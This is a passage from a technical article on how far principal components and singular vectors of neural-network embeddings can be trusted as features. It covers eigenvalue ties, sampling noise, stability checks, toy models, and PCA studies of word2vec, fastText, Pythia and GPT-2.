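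Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, give an example from the North Atlantic in winter. In a reconstruction of the observed weather, the second component is the East Atlantic pattern, with 14.9% of the variance, and the third is the Scandinavian pattern, with 11.5%. One run of the climate model CESM2 gave the same order, but in another run the Scandinavian pattern came second.

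They then counted swaps between two patterns over the South Pacific whose shares of the observed variance differ by only one percentage point. The rates for a selection of the 17 models were:

| Climate model | Runs with a swap | Runs with a swap after removal of the shared response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E3SMv1 | 93% | 43% |
| E3SMv2 | 90% | 48% |
| CESM2 | 54% | 41% |
| CESM1 | 15% | 32% |
| MIROC6 | 2% | 6% |
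| MIROC-ES2L | 0% | 0% |

The shared response is the average over all runs, which includes the effects of greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Shields and colleagues warn that the percentages depend heavily on the choice of runs, so small differences between models mean little.

The highest rates probably have another cause besides noise. If two eigenvalues were tied, chance would reverse their order in about half of the runs. The 93% rate in E3SMv1 suggests that the patterns' true order in that model is the opposite of their order in the observations. After the shared response is removed, the rate is 43%, close to what a near tie would produce.

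Swapping is also the easier problem to repair. If a component matches the wrong pattern almost perfectly, a researcher can relabel it. Shields and colleagues describe automatic procedures that compare each of the first few components with a reference pattern and pick the best match, for example by the correlation between the maps. The procedures work for most climate models, but sometimes the best match depends on the measure of similarity, and someone has to decide by hand. We would expect this if noise had rotated the components by about 40 degrees, because each would then resemble both patterns and relabelling could not restore them.

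In their last test, Shields and colleagues computed the North Atlantic components for sixteen 100-year periods in three runs of one model, E3SMv2, with each period starting ten years after the one before. At least 88% of the comparisons between periods gave a correlation above 0.8 for the first component, but only 30% to 44% did for the third, even though neighbouring periods share 90 years of data. They name close eigenvalues and real change in a warming climate as the likely causes of the weaker agreement.

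### When there are more dimensions than data

A component can also be far from the truth without a near tie. The usual model for studying this is the spiked covariance model, in which each embedding is the sum of one real signal and equal noise in all d directions. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives the angle between the true signal direction and the first component when d and n are both large. Let the noise have variance 1 in every direction, let s be the extra variance that the signal adds along its own direction, and let γ = d/n. Then

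cos²θ = (s²/γ − 1) / (s²/γ + s)

if s² is greater than γ. If it is smaller, the cosine is zero.

When s = 2 and d = n, the true eigenvalues are 3 for the signal and 1 for everything else. Even with this gap, cos²θ is (4 − 1)/(4 + 2) = ½, so the first component is 45 degrees away from the signal.

The mixing formula shows that the error builds up from many small rotations. For n = 400, the typical mixing coefficient between the signal and any single noise direction is √(3/400)/2, or 0.043, an angle of only 2.5 degrees. But there are about 400 noise directions, all at right angles to one another, and together they turn the component by an angle with tangent √400 × 0.043 = 0.87, or 41 degrees, which is close to the exact answer.

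The next table shows the same signal in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The true eigenvalue is 3 in every row.

| Embeddings | Angle from first component to signal | Estimated first eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue from noise alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 409,600 | 5° | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 40,960 | 16° | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | 45° | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2,048 | 60° | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 1,024 | 90° | 9.0 | 9.0 |

As the data set shrinks, the first component moves away from the signal while its estimated variance grows. In the last row, it is perpendicular to the signal, and its estimated variance is three times the signal's true variance. A researcher who judged these components by their eigenvalues would therefore trust the one in the last row most, even though it is the least accurate.

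In theory, the first component loses the signal at a fixed threshold, when s² falls to γ. Nadler shows that in a finite data set the loss can instead be abrupt, at a point that varies from sample to sample. The first component switches to a random direction when the largest noise eigenvalue overtakes the signal's eigenvalue. Above the threshold, some error remains even if the number of dimensions and the amount of data grow in proportion. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* points out that the angle between the first component and the signal's direction shrinks as the signal gets stronger but never reaches zero.

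Comparing spans does not help here because the error is spread over thousands of directions, most of them outside any top-k span a researcher would keep. In a near tie, by contrast, the error stays within a small block.

In real embeddings, the noise varies by direction. The eigenvalues usually fall off, and the leading ones can be large, so noise mixes the leading components less. If all the other eigenvalues are much smaller than λᵢ, the squared tangent of the total error angle is roughly the remaining variance divided by nλᵢ. With 1,000 independent embeddings, a first component that has 10% of the variance is only about 5 degrees off. With the same number of embeddings, if a later component has 0.5% of the variance and the components after it have half of the total, those components alone turn it by at least about 18 degrees, however wide the gaps to its neighbours.

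### What counts as noise for embeddings

These formulas need a value for n and a definition of the population, and neither is obvious for a language model. If a researcher analyzes all the word embeddings in a model's vocabulary and makes claims only about those embeddings, there is no sampling error, and the components are exact. Most claims are broader. For example, a claim about how a model represents sentiment is meant to hold for texts the researcher didn't collect, so the choice of texts is a source of noise.

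Tokens from the same text are not independent observations, because they share a topic, a style and often the same words. In a transformer, each embedding also depends on the tokens before it. Consecutive months of climate data are not independent either. Quadrelli and colleagues used the correlation between each month and the next to estimate that their 168 months were equivalent to between 110 and 150 independent ones.

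For text the reduction can be much larger. Suppose a researcher takes 400 tokens from each of 1,000 texts, and the scores of any two tokens in the same text have a correlation of 0.3. The sample covariance eᵢⱼ is an average of products of two scores. If the two components are independent, the products have a correlation of 0.3² = 0.09 within a text. The effective number of observations is then

400,000 / (1 + 399 × 0.09) ≈ 11,000

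For eigenvalues of 1.10 and 1.00, the estimated error is about 6 degrees using the effective count of tokens, compared with about 1 degree using the raw count. Collecting more texts would reduce the error much more than collecting more tokens from each text.

Noise also comes from the training data, even when the vocabulary is complete. Word2vec, an older system like GloVe, learns from counts of how often words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart explain that random fluctuations in these counts break the exact ties between eigenvalues that their theory predicts, and mix components whose eigenvalues are nearly tied. If the fluctuations are small, components for large branches of the hierarchy still come before those for small branches. Nava and Wyart therefore tested their theory with measures that tolerate mixing.

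Retraining a model from a different random starting point would also change the embeddings, and resampling texts cannot measure this change. The coordinate axes of two separately trained models have no fixed relation, so comparing their components directly is meaningless. A researcher can instead run both models on the same words and compare the words' component scores.

### Checking whether components are stable

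The simplest check is to split the data in half at random, run PCA on each half and compare the results. Each text has to stay whole, because if its tokens end up in both halves, the halves share some of their noise and their results agree too closely. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry? (2026)*, which tests a network that predicts the effects of actions, also keeps related data together. It uses the bootstrap, which draws new data sets of the original size from the data with replacement, and resamples whole episodes 2,000 times.

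The next step is to match the components by computing the alignment between every component from one half and every component from the other. The full table of pairs shows when components have swapped order, which would look like a failure if first were compared only with first and second only with second. *Benchmarking principal component analysis for large-scale single-cell RNA-sequencing* used such a table to compare fast versions of PCA with an exact one. When the fast version ran on a reduced sample of the data, the later components became inaccurate.

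Suppose the table for the first two components is:

| | Component 1, half B | Component 2, half B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component 1, half A | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Component 2, half A | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Each component is 28 degrees from its best match. A swap would have put values near 1 off the diagonal, so this is mixing. The table's singular values, computed after restoring the signs of the dot products, measure how closely the two planes align (one of the 0.47s is negative if the planes nearly coincide). Both singular values are 0.998, so both principal angles are about 4 degrees, and the two halves give nearly the same plane with different axes within it.

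The components computed from each half both have errors, and each uses only half of the data, so for small angles their typical disagreement is about twice the error of a component from the full data set. Repeating the split several times is worthwhile because the two halves of a single split can agree by luck.

The bootstrap uses more data in each run than splitting the sample does, but it underestimates the error when eigenvalues are close or tied, because it treats the sample as if it were the population. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA (2021)* mentions tied eigenvalues as a known difficulty, for which statisticians have proposed several remedies. With 400 observations of two components that both have a true eigenvalue of 1, the sample eigenvalues will differ by about 0.125 on average. The bootstrap treats that chance gap as real and gives an error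 of around 22 degrees, although the true direction is undetermined. Splitting the sample avoids this bias because the sampling noise is independent in each half.

Researchers also use these comparisons to decide what to analyse. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* reports angles between single directions separately for cases where the gap is at least 5% or 10% of the total variance. *Neural FOXP2 (2026)*, which looks for places to intervene in a language model, computes a span in each layer from repeated bootstrap samples and scores its stability as 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles. It excludes layers with low scores from the intervention.

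If single components agree across splits, a researcher can interpret them one at a time, though the problems of overlap and correlation exist even without noise. If only the spans agree, Pinto and Dias recommend restating the claim as one about the subspace. In the example from Nava and Wyart, the claim would be that components 3 and 4 together separate flowers from trees and birds from fish, and neither component would be given a name. Finding the axes for those two contrasts then requires information other than variance, which rotation methods try to use.

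## Tests on models whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers have nothing definite to check a component against, even if the component is stable. With smaller systems, they can specify a model with features they have chosen, or train a small network on a task that requires particular features, and then compare the components with those features.

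### Words made of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) builds a model of this kind to explain why king − man + woman comes out near queen. Each word in the model is a list of d values, one for each attribute, such as royal or not royal, and female or male. Each value is +1 or −1. Every combination of values is a word, so there are 2ᵈ words.

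The attributes determine which words appear near each other. Let M be the rate at which two words occur together, divided by the rate we would expect if they were unrelated. Each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, both values of every attribute are equally common, and each attribute multiplies M by 1 + s if the two words share its value and by 1 − s if they differ. Suppose royal has strength 0.5 and female has strength 0.3. "King" and "queen" are both royal but differ in female, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as often as unrelated words. "King" and "woman" differ in both attributes, so they occur together only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 times as often as unrelated words.

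Methods such as GloVe use the logarithm of M, which turns the products into sums. If two words have the values a and b for some attribute, that attribute contributes δ + γab to log M, where

γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s))

and δ = ½ log(1 − s²). This gives log(1 + s) when a and b are equal and log(1 − s) when they are opposite. Now let aₖ be the vector that lists the value of attribute k for every word, and let **1** be the vector of ones. Summing over the attributes gives the whole matrix:

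log M = (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)**11**ᵀ + γ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + γ₂a₂a₂ᵀ + …

Because every combination of attributes exists, the attribute vectors aᵢ are perpendicular to one another and to **1**. If we multiply log M by a₁, all the other terms vanish, leaving 2ᵈγ₁a₁. Each aᵢ is therefore an eigenvector of log M, with eigenvalue 2ᵈγᵢ.

To turn this into embeddings, multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue and use its entries as one coordinate of the words. An eigenvector of log M is thus, up to scale, the list of the words' scores on one principal component. (The constant vector shifts every word equally and disappears when we subtract the mean.)

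With the strengths above, the row for "king" in log M is (0.67, 0.05, −0.43, −1.05), where the columns are "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Its dot product with the royal vector (1, 1, −1, −1) is 0.67 + 0.05 + 0.43 + 1.05 = 2.20. The product is also 2.20 for "queen", and it is −2.20 for "man" and "woman". The table also shows the results when both strengths are 0.5.

| Vector | King | Queen | Man | Woman | Eigenvalue, strengths 0.5 and 0.3 | Eigenvalue, both strengths 0.5 |
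| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Royal | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Female | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.24 | 2.20 |
| Royal + female | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | not an eigenvector | 2.20 |
| Royal − female | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | not an eigenvector | 2.20 |

Each component matches exactly one attribute if the attributes differ in strength. If they are equally strong, their eigenvalues are equal, and every rotation of the components within the plane is equally valid. In one valid pair, the first component puts "queen" and "man" at opposite ends and "king" and "woman" at zero, and the second puts "king" and "woman" at opposite ends. A component like this also appeared in the four-word example at the start, where overlap between the gender and royalty directions caused it. Here the two directions are perpendicular and the words are perfectly balanced, so the equal eigenvalues alone produce it.

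If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, log M contains extra terms that link the attributes to the constant vector. Korchinski and colleagues show that the eigenvectors are then weighted sums of the attributes and a constant, so they match single attributes only approximately. Subtracting the mean of every row and column removes the extra terms.

### Why analogies survive a tie

The analogy king − man + woman = queen depends only on differences between embeddings, which stay the same however we rotate the axes. It requires the span of the two components, which the tie does not change. In simulations with eight attributes, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings from log M solved every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions, however the strengths were distributed.

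So researchers can't learn anything about the individual axes from success on analogies, which can even favour the wrong axes. If we keep only the royal component, king − man + woman gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which matches "king" and "queen" equally well. If we keep only the mixed component from the table, the sum is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, which matches only "queen".

Unlike embeddings built from the logarithm of M, those built from M itself can have components that combine attributes. The eigenvalues of M are products, such as 2ᵈ for the constant vector, 2ᵈs₁ for the first attribute, and 2ᵈs₁s₂ for a vector that marks whether a word's first two attributes agree. If those attributes are royal and female, this vector separates "king" and "woman" from "queen" and "man". If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product of the first two is 0.72, so the agreement vector comes before the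 third attribute and would be misread by a researcher who expected one attribute per component.

When the strengths are nearly equal, the eigenvalues of M form bands. With eight attributes, there is a band of 8 eigenvalues for single attributes, then one of 28 for products of two attributes and one of 56 for products of three. Korchinski and colleagues found perfect accuracy only when the embedding included complete bands, at 9, 37 or 93 dimensions counting the constant vector.

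### How common are ties in real word statistics?

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues assumed in an earlier theory that word meanings are spread evenly in all directions. In that case, the non-zero eigenvalues of log M would all be equal, and the choice of principal components among them would be arbitrary. Korchinski and colleagues computed the eigenvalues from Wikipedia and found a broad distribution, so the leading components of real word embeddings are not arbitrary in this way.

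Eigenvalues that span a wide range can still include many near ties. Suppose 300 eigenvalues fall from 100 to 1 by the same proportion at each step. Each is then only about 1.5% smaller than the one before. With 10,000 independent observations, the typical mixing coefficient between neighbours would be about 0.65, which is far too large to justify naming single components.

Missing words create a similar difficulty. Real vocabularies don't contain every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues randomly deleted 85% of the words from a model with 12 attributes. About 614 words remained, and analogies still worked very well. But in a random sample of that size, two attributes typically have a correlation of about 1/√614, or 0.04, which turns the components away from the attributes' directions. If an attribute's strength γ is the variance of its coordinate, the formula for correlated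 features gives an angle of about 4 degrees for strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, but about 37 degrees for strengths of 0.50 and 0.51.

The paper's general argument for robustness to missing data assumes that no eigenvalues are tied. Claims about single components need this assumption, but analogies don't, because they use only the components' span. Korchinski and colleagues also acknowledge that real words have several meanings and that attributes may be hierarchical. The hierarchy that Nava and Wyart studied, for example, has exactly tied eigenvalues.

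### Singular vectors of an attention head

A model's weight matrices contain directions too, and these may reflect what the model uses better than the variance of its embeddings does. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information one token takes from another. For a token r and an earlier token s, a head computes the score rᵀΩs, where Ω is a matrix of learned weights. It then converts the scores of all the candidate tokens into shares that add up to 1. With the SVD of Ω, the score becomes

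rᵀΩs = σ₁(r · u₁)(v₁ · s) + σ₂(r · u₂)(v₂ · s) + …

A term is large if r has a large component along uₖ and s has a large component along vₖ. If a head should respond when r contains one feature and s contains another, the simplest solution is to make u₁ the direction of the first feature and v₁ the direction of the second.

The toy model has 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each token is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by a random strength. The network must recover the strengths from the token and make the attention head match a target that depends on chosen pairs of features. It learns the feature directions and the head's weights together.

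Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. Because the feature strengths were independent and had equal variance, the tokens varied equally in all directions, and PCA on them would have given ten components with equal variance. When Franco and colleagues added a head with one target pair, Ω developed a single large singular value whose singular vectors aligned with the two features. The tokens still varied about equally in every direction, so PCA on them could not have found the features that were visible in the weights.

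In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, with targets that declined in equal steps from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values had the same order as the targets.

Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, so they could match the features only if the features became perpendicular too. In a run with four pairs, the first singular vector reached its feature at about step 1,500 of training. The second moved until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly away from the first feature. Franco and colleagues explain that overlapping features make the strengths harder to recover, so training pushes the features apart, and the head's weights can then align with them.

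### What the theorem covers

For a head with one target pair, x and y, the main theorem of Franco and colleagues gives the singular vectors after training:

u₁ ∝ Σₓ⁻¹x and v₁ ∝ Σᵧ⁻¹y

Here Σₓ is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the features that can occur in the first token, and Σᵧ is the same sum for the second token. Franco and colleagues call these vectors whitened features. The dot product of u₁ with a token equals the dot product of the feature with the token after whitening both, that is, after rescaling the space so that no direction dominates. If the features are already spread evenly in all directions, Σₓ is a multiple of the identity and u₁ points along x.

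If they don't, the singular vector detects the feature without pointing along it. Suppose two features lie in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with x = (1, 0) and the other feature at (0.5, 0.87). Then Σₓ⁻¹x is (1, −0.58), which is 30 degrees from x and perpendicular to the other feature, so it doesn't respond to that feature. If the two features have equal variance, their first principal component lies halfway between them and responds to both equally. It is also 30 degrees from x, so both vectors have an alignment of 0.87 with x.

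The formal theorem assumes more than its informal summary suggests. With more features than dimensions, no Ω can give a score of exactly 1 for the target pair and 0 for all others. Franco and colleagues therefore define the target using the matrix that comes closest in the least-squares sense. This matrix already contains the whitened features, so the whitening comes from the choice of target. The proof shows that training recovers this matrix and that the solution is unique.

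A further theorem bounds the angle between u₁ and x when the features are spread slightly unevenly. Its measure of unevenness is zero for perfectly even features, and the theorem limits the angle only when this measure is below about 0.11 for both sets. In GPT-2, with the directions from a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for the true features, the measure ranges from 10 to 55 depending on the layer. The theorem therefore does not limit the angle in GPT-2, so Franco and colleagues ran an experiment on the toy model. They fixed its features, stretched the space along a random direction until the unevenness reached 50, and trained only the head.

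The mean cosine between the features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which Franco and colleagues call good alignment. But a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, and in this ten-dimensional space a random direction would have an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular axes. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σₓ, which undoes the whitening, improved the match considerably, as the theorem predicts. In a real model, this correction would require an estimate of Σₓ, and so of the features themselves.

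### The missing test with equal targets

The declining targets in these experiments prevent ties between singular values. If two pairs had the same target and the head represented them equally well, their singular values would be equal. The singular vectors would then be arbitrary mixtures of features, even though the head would work perfectly.

Franco and colleagues varied the number of features, how often features occur, the size of the head, the number of tokens, the weighting of the two jobs and the random seed. Alignment was robust to all of these over wide ranges. But these runs always used targets of 24, 21, 18 and 15, and every other experiment with several pairs also used unequal targets. Their theorem on why features become perpendicular also assumes unequal singular values. The results therefore don't show how far apart two targets must be for the singular vectors to separate them,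 which one would need to know to interpret a real head.

Another experiment in the appendices tested a five-dimensional head with more pairs than dimensions, up to ten. The strongest pairs still had a singular vector each, while the weakest all shared the last one. Naming that vector after just one of their features would miss the others.

### Tests on Pythia and GPT-2

In trained models, Franco and colleagues instead tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms in the sum for the attention score should be large. They used heads that other researchers had linked to a simple task, in which the model completes a sentence containing two names with the name that isn't repeated. For each head, they split up the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens.

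In Pythia-160M, a small open model with copies saved throughout training, the sums became sparser as training progressed. By the end, one to four of the 64 singular vectors in each head were typically enough to reach the total. This count may slightly overstate the support for the hypothesis, because terms can be negative, and a few positive ones can reach the total while others cancel. The Pythia results come from a single sentence, and the sums in some heads were much less sparse. In GPT-2, Franco and colleagues averaged over 128 sentences, and the count was again small for most heads.

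A sparse sum could also arise because a head has a few very large singular values. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same. With the rotated vectors, sparsity no longer increased during training, so the increase must depend on the vectors' particular directions.

The control is less informative about whether each singular vector is one feature. If two features were mixed across two singular vectors with nearly equal singular values, each feature would need two terms, which still counts as sparse. A random rotation over all 64 dimensions would destroy this pattern as thoroughly as it would if each vector were one feature. A more specific test would rotate only within groups of singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal, and check whether the sums became less sparse.

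The largest terms in Pythia often corresponded to some of the smallest singular values. This is further evidence against the explanation based on a few large singular values. It also differs from the toy model, where the most important pair had the largest singular value. A term depends on the tokens as well as on σₖ, so a direction with a small singular value can dominate if the tokens have large components along it. Keeping only the top singular vectors of such a head would discard the directions that contribute most on this task.

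Franco and colleagues also mention that some singular vectors in real models may align with directions that many features share, rather than with any one feature. They did not examine individual features in Pythia or GPT-2, and rely on earlier studies that found such directions interpretable.

### An easy feature and a hard one

The size of a component can also be misleading when there is no tie or overlap. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property is the value of a single input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The remaining inputs are noise. The two properties are independent, each is true half of the time, and each has its own output, so the task needs them equally. The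 trained networks reported both perfectly on new data.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explains. The easy feature explains over 50% and the hard one around 5%, according to a later discussion of these experiments in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A feature that is true half of the time explains variance equal to a quarter of the squared distance between the average embeddings with and without it. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that the easy feature moves the embedding about three times as far as the hard one.

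A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, which differ only in the easy feature. The hard feature appears on the third component. When the networks had to report two, three or four easy features, the hard one moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth component, respectively. In one network, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top components and ran the output layer on them. Two components were enough for the network to report the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

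They also checked that the network uses both directions. Adding the average difference between embeddings with and without the hard feature changed the network's answer about that feature but not about the easy one. Adding the corresponding difference for the easy feature changed only the answer about the easy feature. The hard feature required a smaller addition, which would be expected if the output layer is more sensitive along its direction.

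### Where the difference in variance comes from

Part of the cause is the order of learning. A linear probe can read the easy feature from even an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so training has little left to improve. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap shrank, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The variance it explained also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

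Another part of the gap comes from how networks compute hard features. To compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, for example, a network can check that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can detect each of the two permitted cases separately. These intermediate results account for variance that a regression on the final answer doesn't capture. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs. This did not close the gap on its own, but it did in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard feature sometimes accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

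Features that were true in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features that were true in 50%, even though the networks output both with almost perfect accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they receive more training on them. Some of the difference also follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1. If both features moved the embedding by the same distance, the rarer one would still explain only 36% as much variance.

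The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. In small transformers, features that came earlier in the network's output tended to explain more variance, as did features with more possible values. ResNets, a type of image network, were biased towards shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, could reverse the bias in simple networks with some training algorithms.

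The bias helps PCA isolate easy features but makes other features harder to find. If an easy feature has ten times the variance of the next one, noise and small correlations will barely rotate its component. But that large variance also pushes other features into lower-ranked components, where the gaps in variance are smaller and few researchers look. A component's rank therefore depends partly on how difficult and common its feature is and how early the model learned it, so a researcher can't infer the feature's importance to the model from the component's eigenvalue.

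Giving every component equal weight would not solve this either. In the network with two outputs, the hidden layer has 64 dimensions, but the output layer can respond to only two of them. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the later paper that the rest is noise with respect to behaviour, so an analysis that ignored variance would treat the noise like the features. They don't think experiments that change the model remove the bias completely, because researchers usually use PCA or a similar method to choose which directions to test, and so would not test a feature that the method missed.

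### From toy models to large ones

In the networks with an easy and a hard feature, a direction can be essential to the task and still explain only about 5% of the variance. In the attribute model, a tie in variance can hide perfectly clean features from PCA. These models are small, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, so the results rule out any argument that infers meaning directly from variance, whatever happens in larger models.

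Toy models can't show how often such problems occur in practice, because their designers choose the conditions that determine this. Korchinski and colleagues gave every combination of attributes a word, so the attributes were uncorrelated. Lampinen and colleagues made their features independent. In ordinary text, properties such as topic, style and grammar are correlated, and no one knows how many features a large model has or how their variances are distributed. The toy attention head has only two to three times as many features as dimensions, and its designers spaced the targets apart.

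Lampinen and colleagues cite similar results from Thomas Fel and colleagues, who studied larger image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Those networks also tended to learn simpler features earlier and rely on them more, although complex features still contributed to their decisions.

Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a model with hundreds or thousands of features, some complex but important ones would be lost among the easy ones in any typical plot. They base this on networks with one to four easy features, where the complex feature shifted by one component for each easy feature added. All the easy features in those networks were equally common. A language model has rare properties that are easy to compute and common ones that are hard, and these experiments don't show which would appear in the earlier components.

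## What principal components show in trained language models

In trained language models, where the features are unknown, evidence about components is indirect. Researchers read the words that score highest and lowest on a component, retrain the model to see whether the same components return, or count how many components a classifier needs to predict a property. Much of this work studied older models, such as word2vec and similar systems from the 2010s and GPT-2 from 2019.

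### Reading the ends of a component

The usual way to interpret a component of word embeddings is to sort the vocabulary by its score on that component and look at both ends of the list. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, did this for several Russian models, including a fastText model trained on the Russian Wikipedia. FastText extends word2vec by building a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. In the Wikipedia model, component 1 picked out function words such as prepositions and conjunctions, component 2 foreign words, component 3 names, and component 6 fairy-tale characters. Component 5 picked out Wikipedia authors and words from the site's discussion pages, which a model trained on novels would be unlikely to represent.

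Some components are harder to name because their two ends are about different things. In a model trained on Russian books, component 4 has words about military orders at one end ("ordered", "headquarters") and words about love, the soul and passion at the other. Each end is easy to interpret, but the two are not opposites. PCA could produce such a component from two separate topics. A word that belongs to one topic rarely belongs to the other, so the strengths of the two topic features are negatively correlated, and the direction of greatest variance runs from one topic to the other.

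Zobnin also proposed a numerical measure of interpretability. It multiplies each pair of words' scores on a component by the dot product of their embeddings, then adds up the results for all pairs. The total is high if similar words have similar scores. If W is the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, each scaled to length 1, the measure for component k is the k-th diagonal entry of (WᵀW)². Along the singular vectors, this entry is σₖ⁴, the fourth power of the singular value. The measure therefore ranks the components by size, so it can't provide independent evidence that larger components are more interpretable.

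### Which components return after retraining

Retraining a model changes the coordinates of its word embeddings, but Zobnin argues that the similarities between words should barely change. If so, the old and new embeddings differ only by a rotation. Expressing each set in its own principal components removes the rotation if the singular values are distinct.

To test this, Zobnin trained two 100-dimensional fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia. For each component, he took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words and pooled them, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. He measured the overlap between two components as the number of words their pooled sets share. He then paired the two components with the largest overlap, set them aside, and repeated this for the rest. The difference in rank within a pair, which he calls the alignment shift, shows whether components changed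 order.

The leading components overlapped heavily, far more than the models' original coordinates did. Their alignment shifts were almost zero. The later components had very similar singular values, and Zobnin concluded that they could not be determined uniquely with high confidence.

The overlap count is strict, because even a small rotation of a component replaces some of the words with the most extreme scores. The next table gives the expected overlap for a vocabulary of 100,000 words, assuming that the scores are Gaussian and the component has rotated towards another component of equal variance.

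| Rotation of the component | Expected shared words out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 6° | 85 |
| 28° | 38 |
| 45° | 14 |
| 90° | 0.1 |

Heavy-tailed scores would raise the middle figures, since a word with a very extreme score stays near the end of the list after a moderate rotation. The two models may share a plane but divide it along different axes, which comparing single components can't detect, so a low overlap doesn't mean that a later component is pure noise. Both models learned from the same text, so the test measures the effect of randomness in training. A different collection of Russian texts might change even the leading components.

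### The same information at different ranks

*Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019) reported a more favourable result for Czech, after correlating the components of several models with parts of speech. In the encoder of a Czech–English translation model, which reads the Czech sentence, component 1 had verbs at one end and nouns at the other. Three training runs from different random starting points gave the same pattern. In the decoder of an English–Czech model, which writes the Czech sentence, component 1 separated adjectives from nouns, and component 2 separated verbs from both.

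Unlike in the translation encoder, the first two components of word2vec embeddings trained on the same Czech text had little to do with parts of speech. The correlations with nouns and verbs appeared in components 3 to 5. Yet a small neural network could predict parts of speech from the word2vec embeddings with 95% accuracy, about the same as from the translation encoder.

Musil suggests that translation models represent parts of speech more directly because translation depends on them more. This explanation is plausible, but a feature's rank among the principal components is not enough to confirm it, because the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained gave very different variances to two features that their task needed equally.

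In a model trained to judge film reviews, component 1 ran from words such as "stupidity" to words such as "brilliant", and component 2 from "average" and "uninteresting" to "absolutely" and "biggest". Musil interprets these components as positivity and intensity. Plotted on the two components, the words form a triangle, because strongly positive and strongly negative words are both intense. The two scores are therefore not independent, although PCA makes them uncorrelated. No component in this model had a correlation above 0.07 with any part of speech.

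### Properties that need many components

Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, measured how many principal components a linear classifier needs to predict properties of words. They used 300-dimensional fastText embeddings of 7,997 Polish word forms that begin with a consonant cluster. For each property, they trained a classifier on the first 2 components, then on the first 5, 10, 50 and so on up to all 300. They tested it on each word after training on all the others.

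The first 50 components account for 55% of the variance, and the first 100 account for 73%. The table shows roughly how many components the classifier needed to approach its best accuracy. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

| Property | Baseline | Accuracy with all 300 components | Components needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 49% | 99% | 10 |
| Person | 60% | 99% | 50 |
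| Number | 65% | 96% | 50 |
| Case | 28% | 89% | 50 |
| Gender (three classes) | 38% | 87% | 100 |
| Aspect (completed or ongoing action) | 60% | 97% | 100 |
| Number of consonants in the cluster | 57% | 81% | at least 200 |
| How easily the prefix separates from the stem | 56% | 82% | at least 200 |
| Markedness of the cluster | 30% | 82% | at least 250 |

Markedness describes how far a consonant cluster departs from the most common pattern across languages, in which consonants get louder towards the vowel. Orzechowska and Baayen conclude that grammatical properties account for much of the variance, while properties of sound are spread thinly over all the components. They repeated the analysis with word2vec, which doesn't use spelling. Accuracy was lower, but grammatical properties again needed fewer components than properties of sound.

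The result for tense shows that the span of the first ten components contains nearly everything a linear classifier needs to identify tense. It doesn't show that any one of the ten is a tense component, because the classifier can combine them in any proportion. The choice of words also favours tense, because the 7,997 forms come from only 418 dictionary words, an average of 19 forms each. Differences between forms of the same word therefore make up more of the variance than they would in a list with one form per word.

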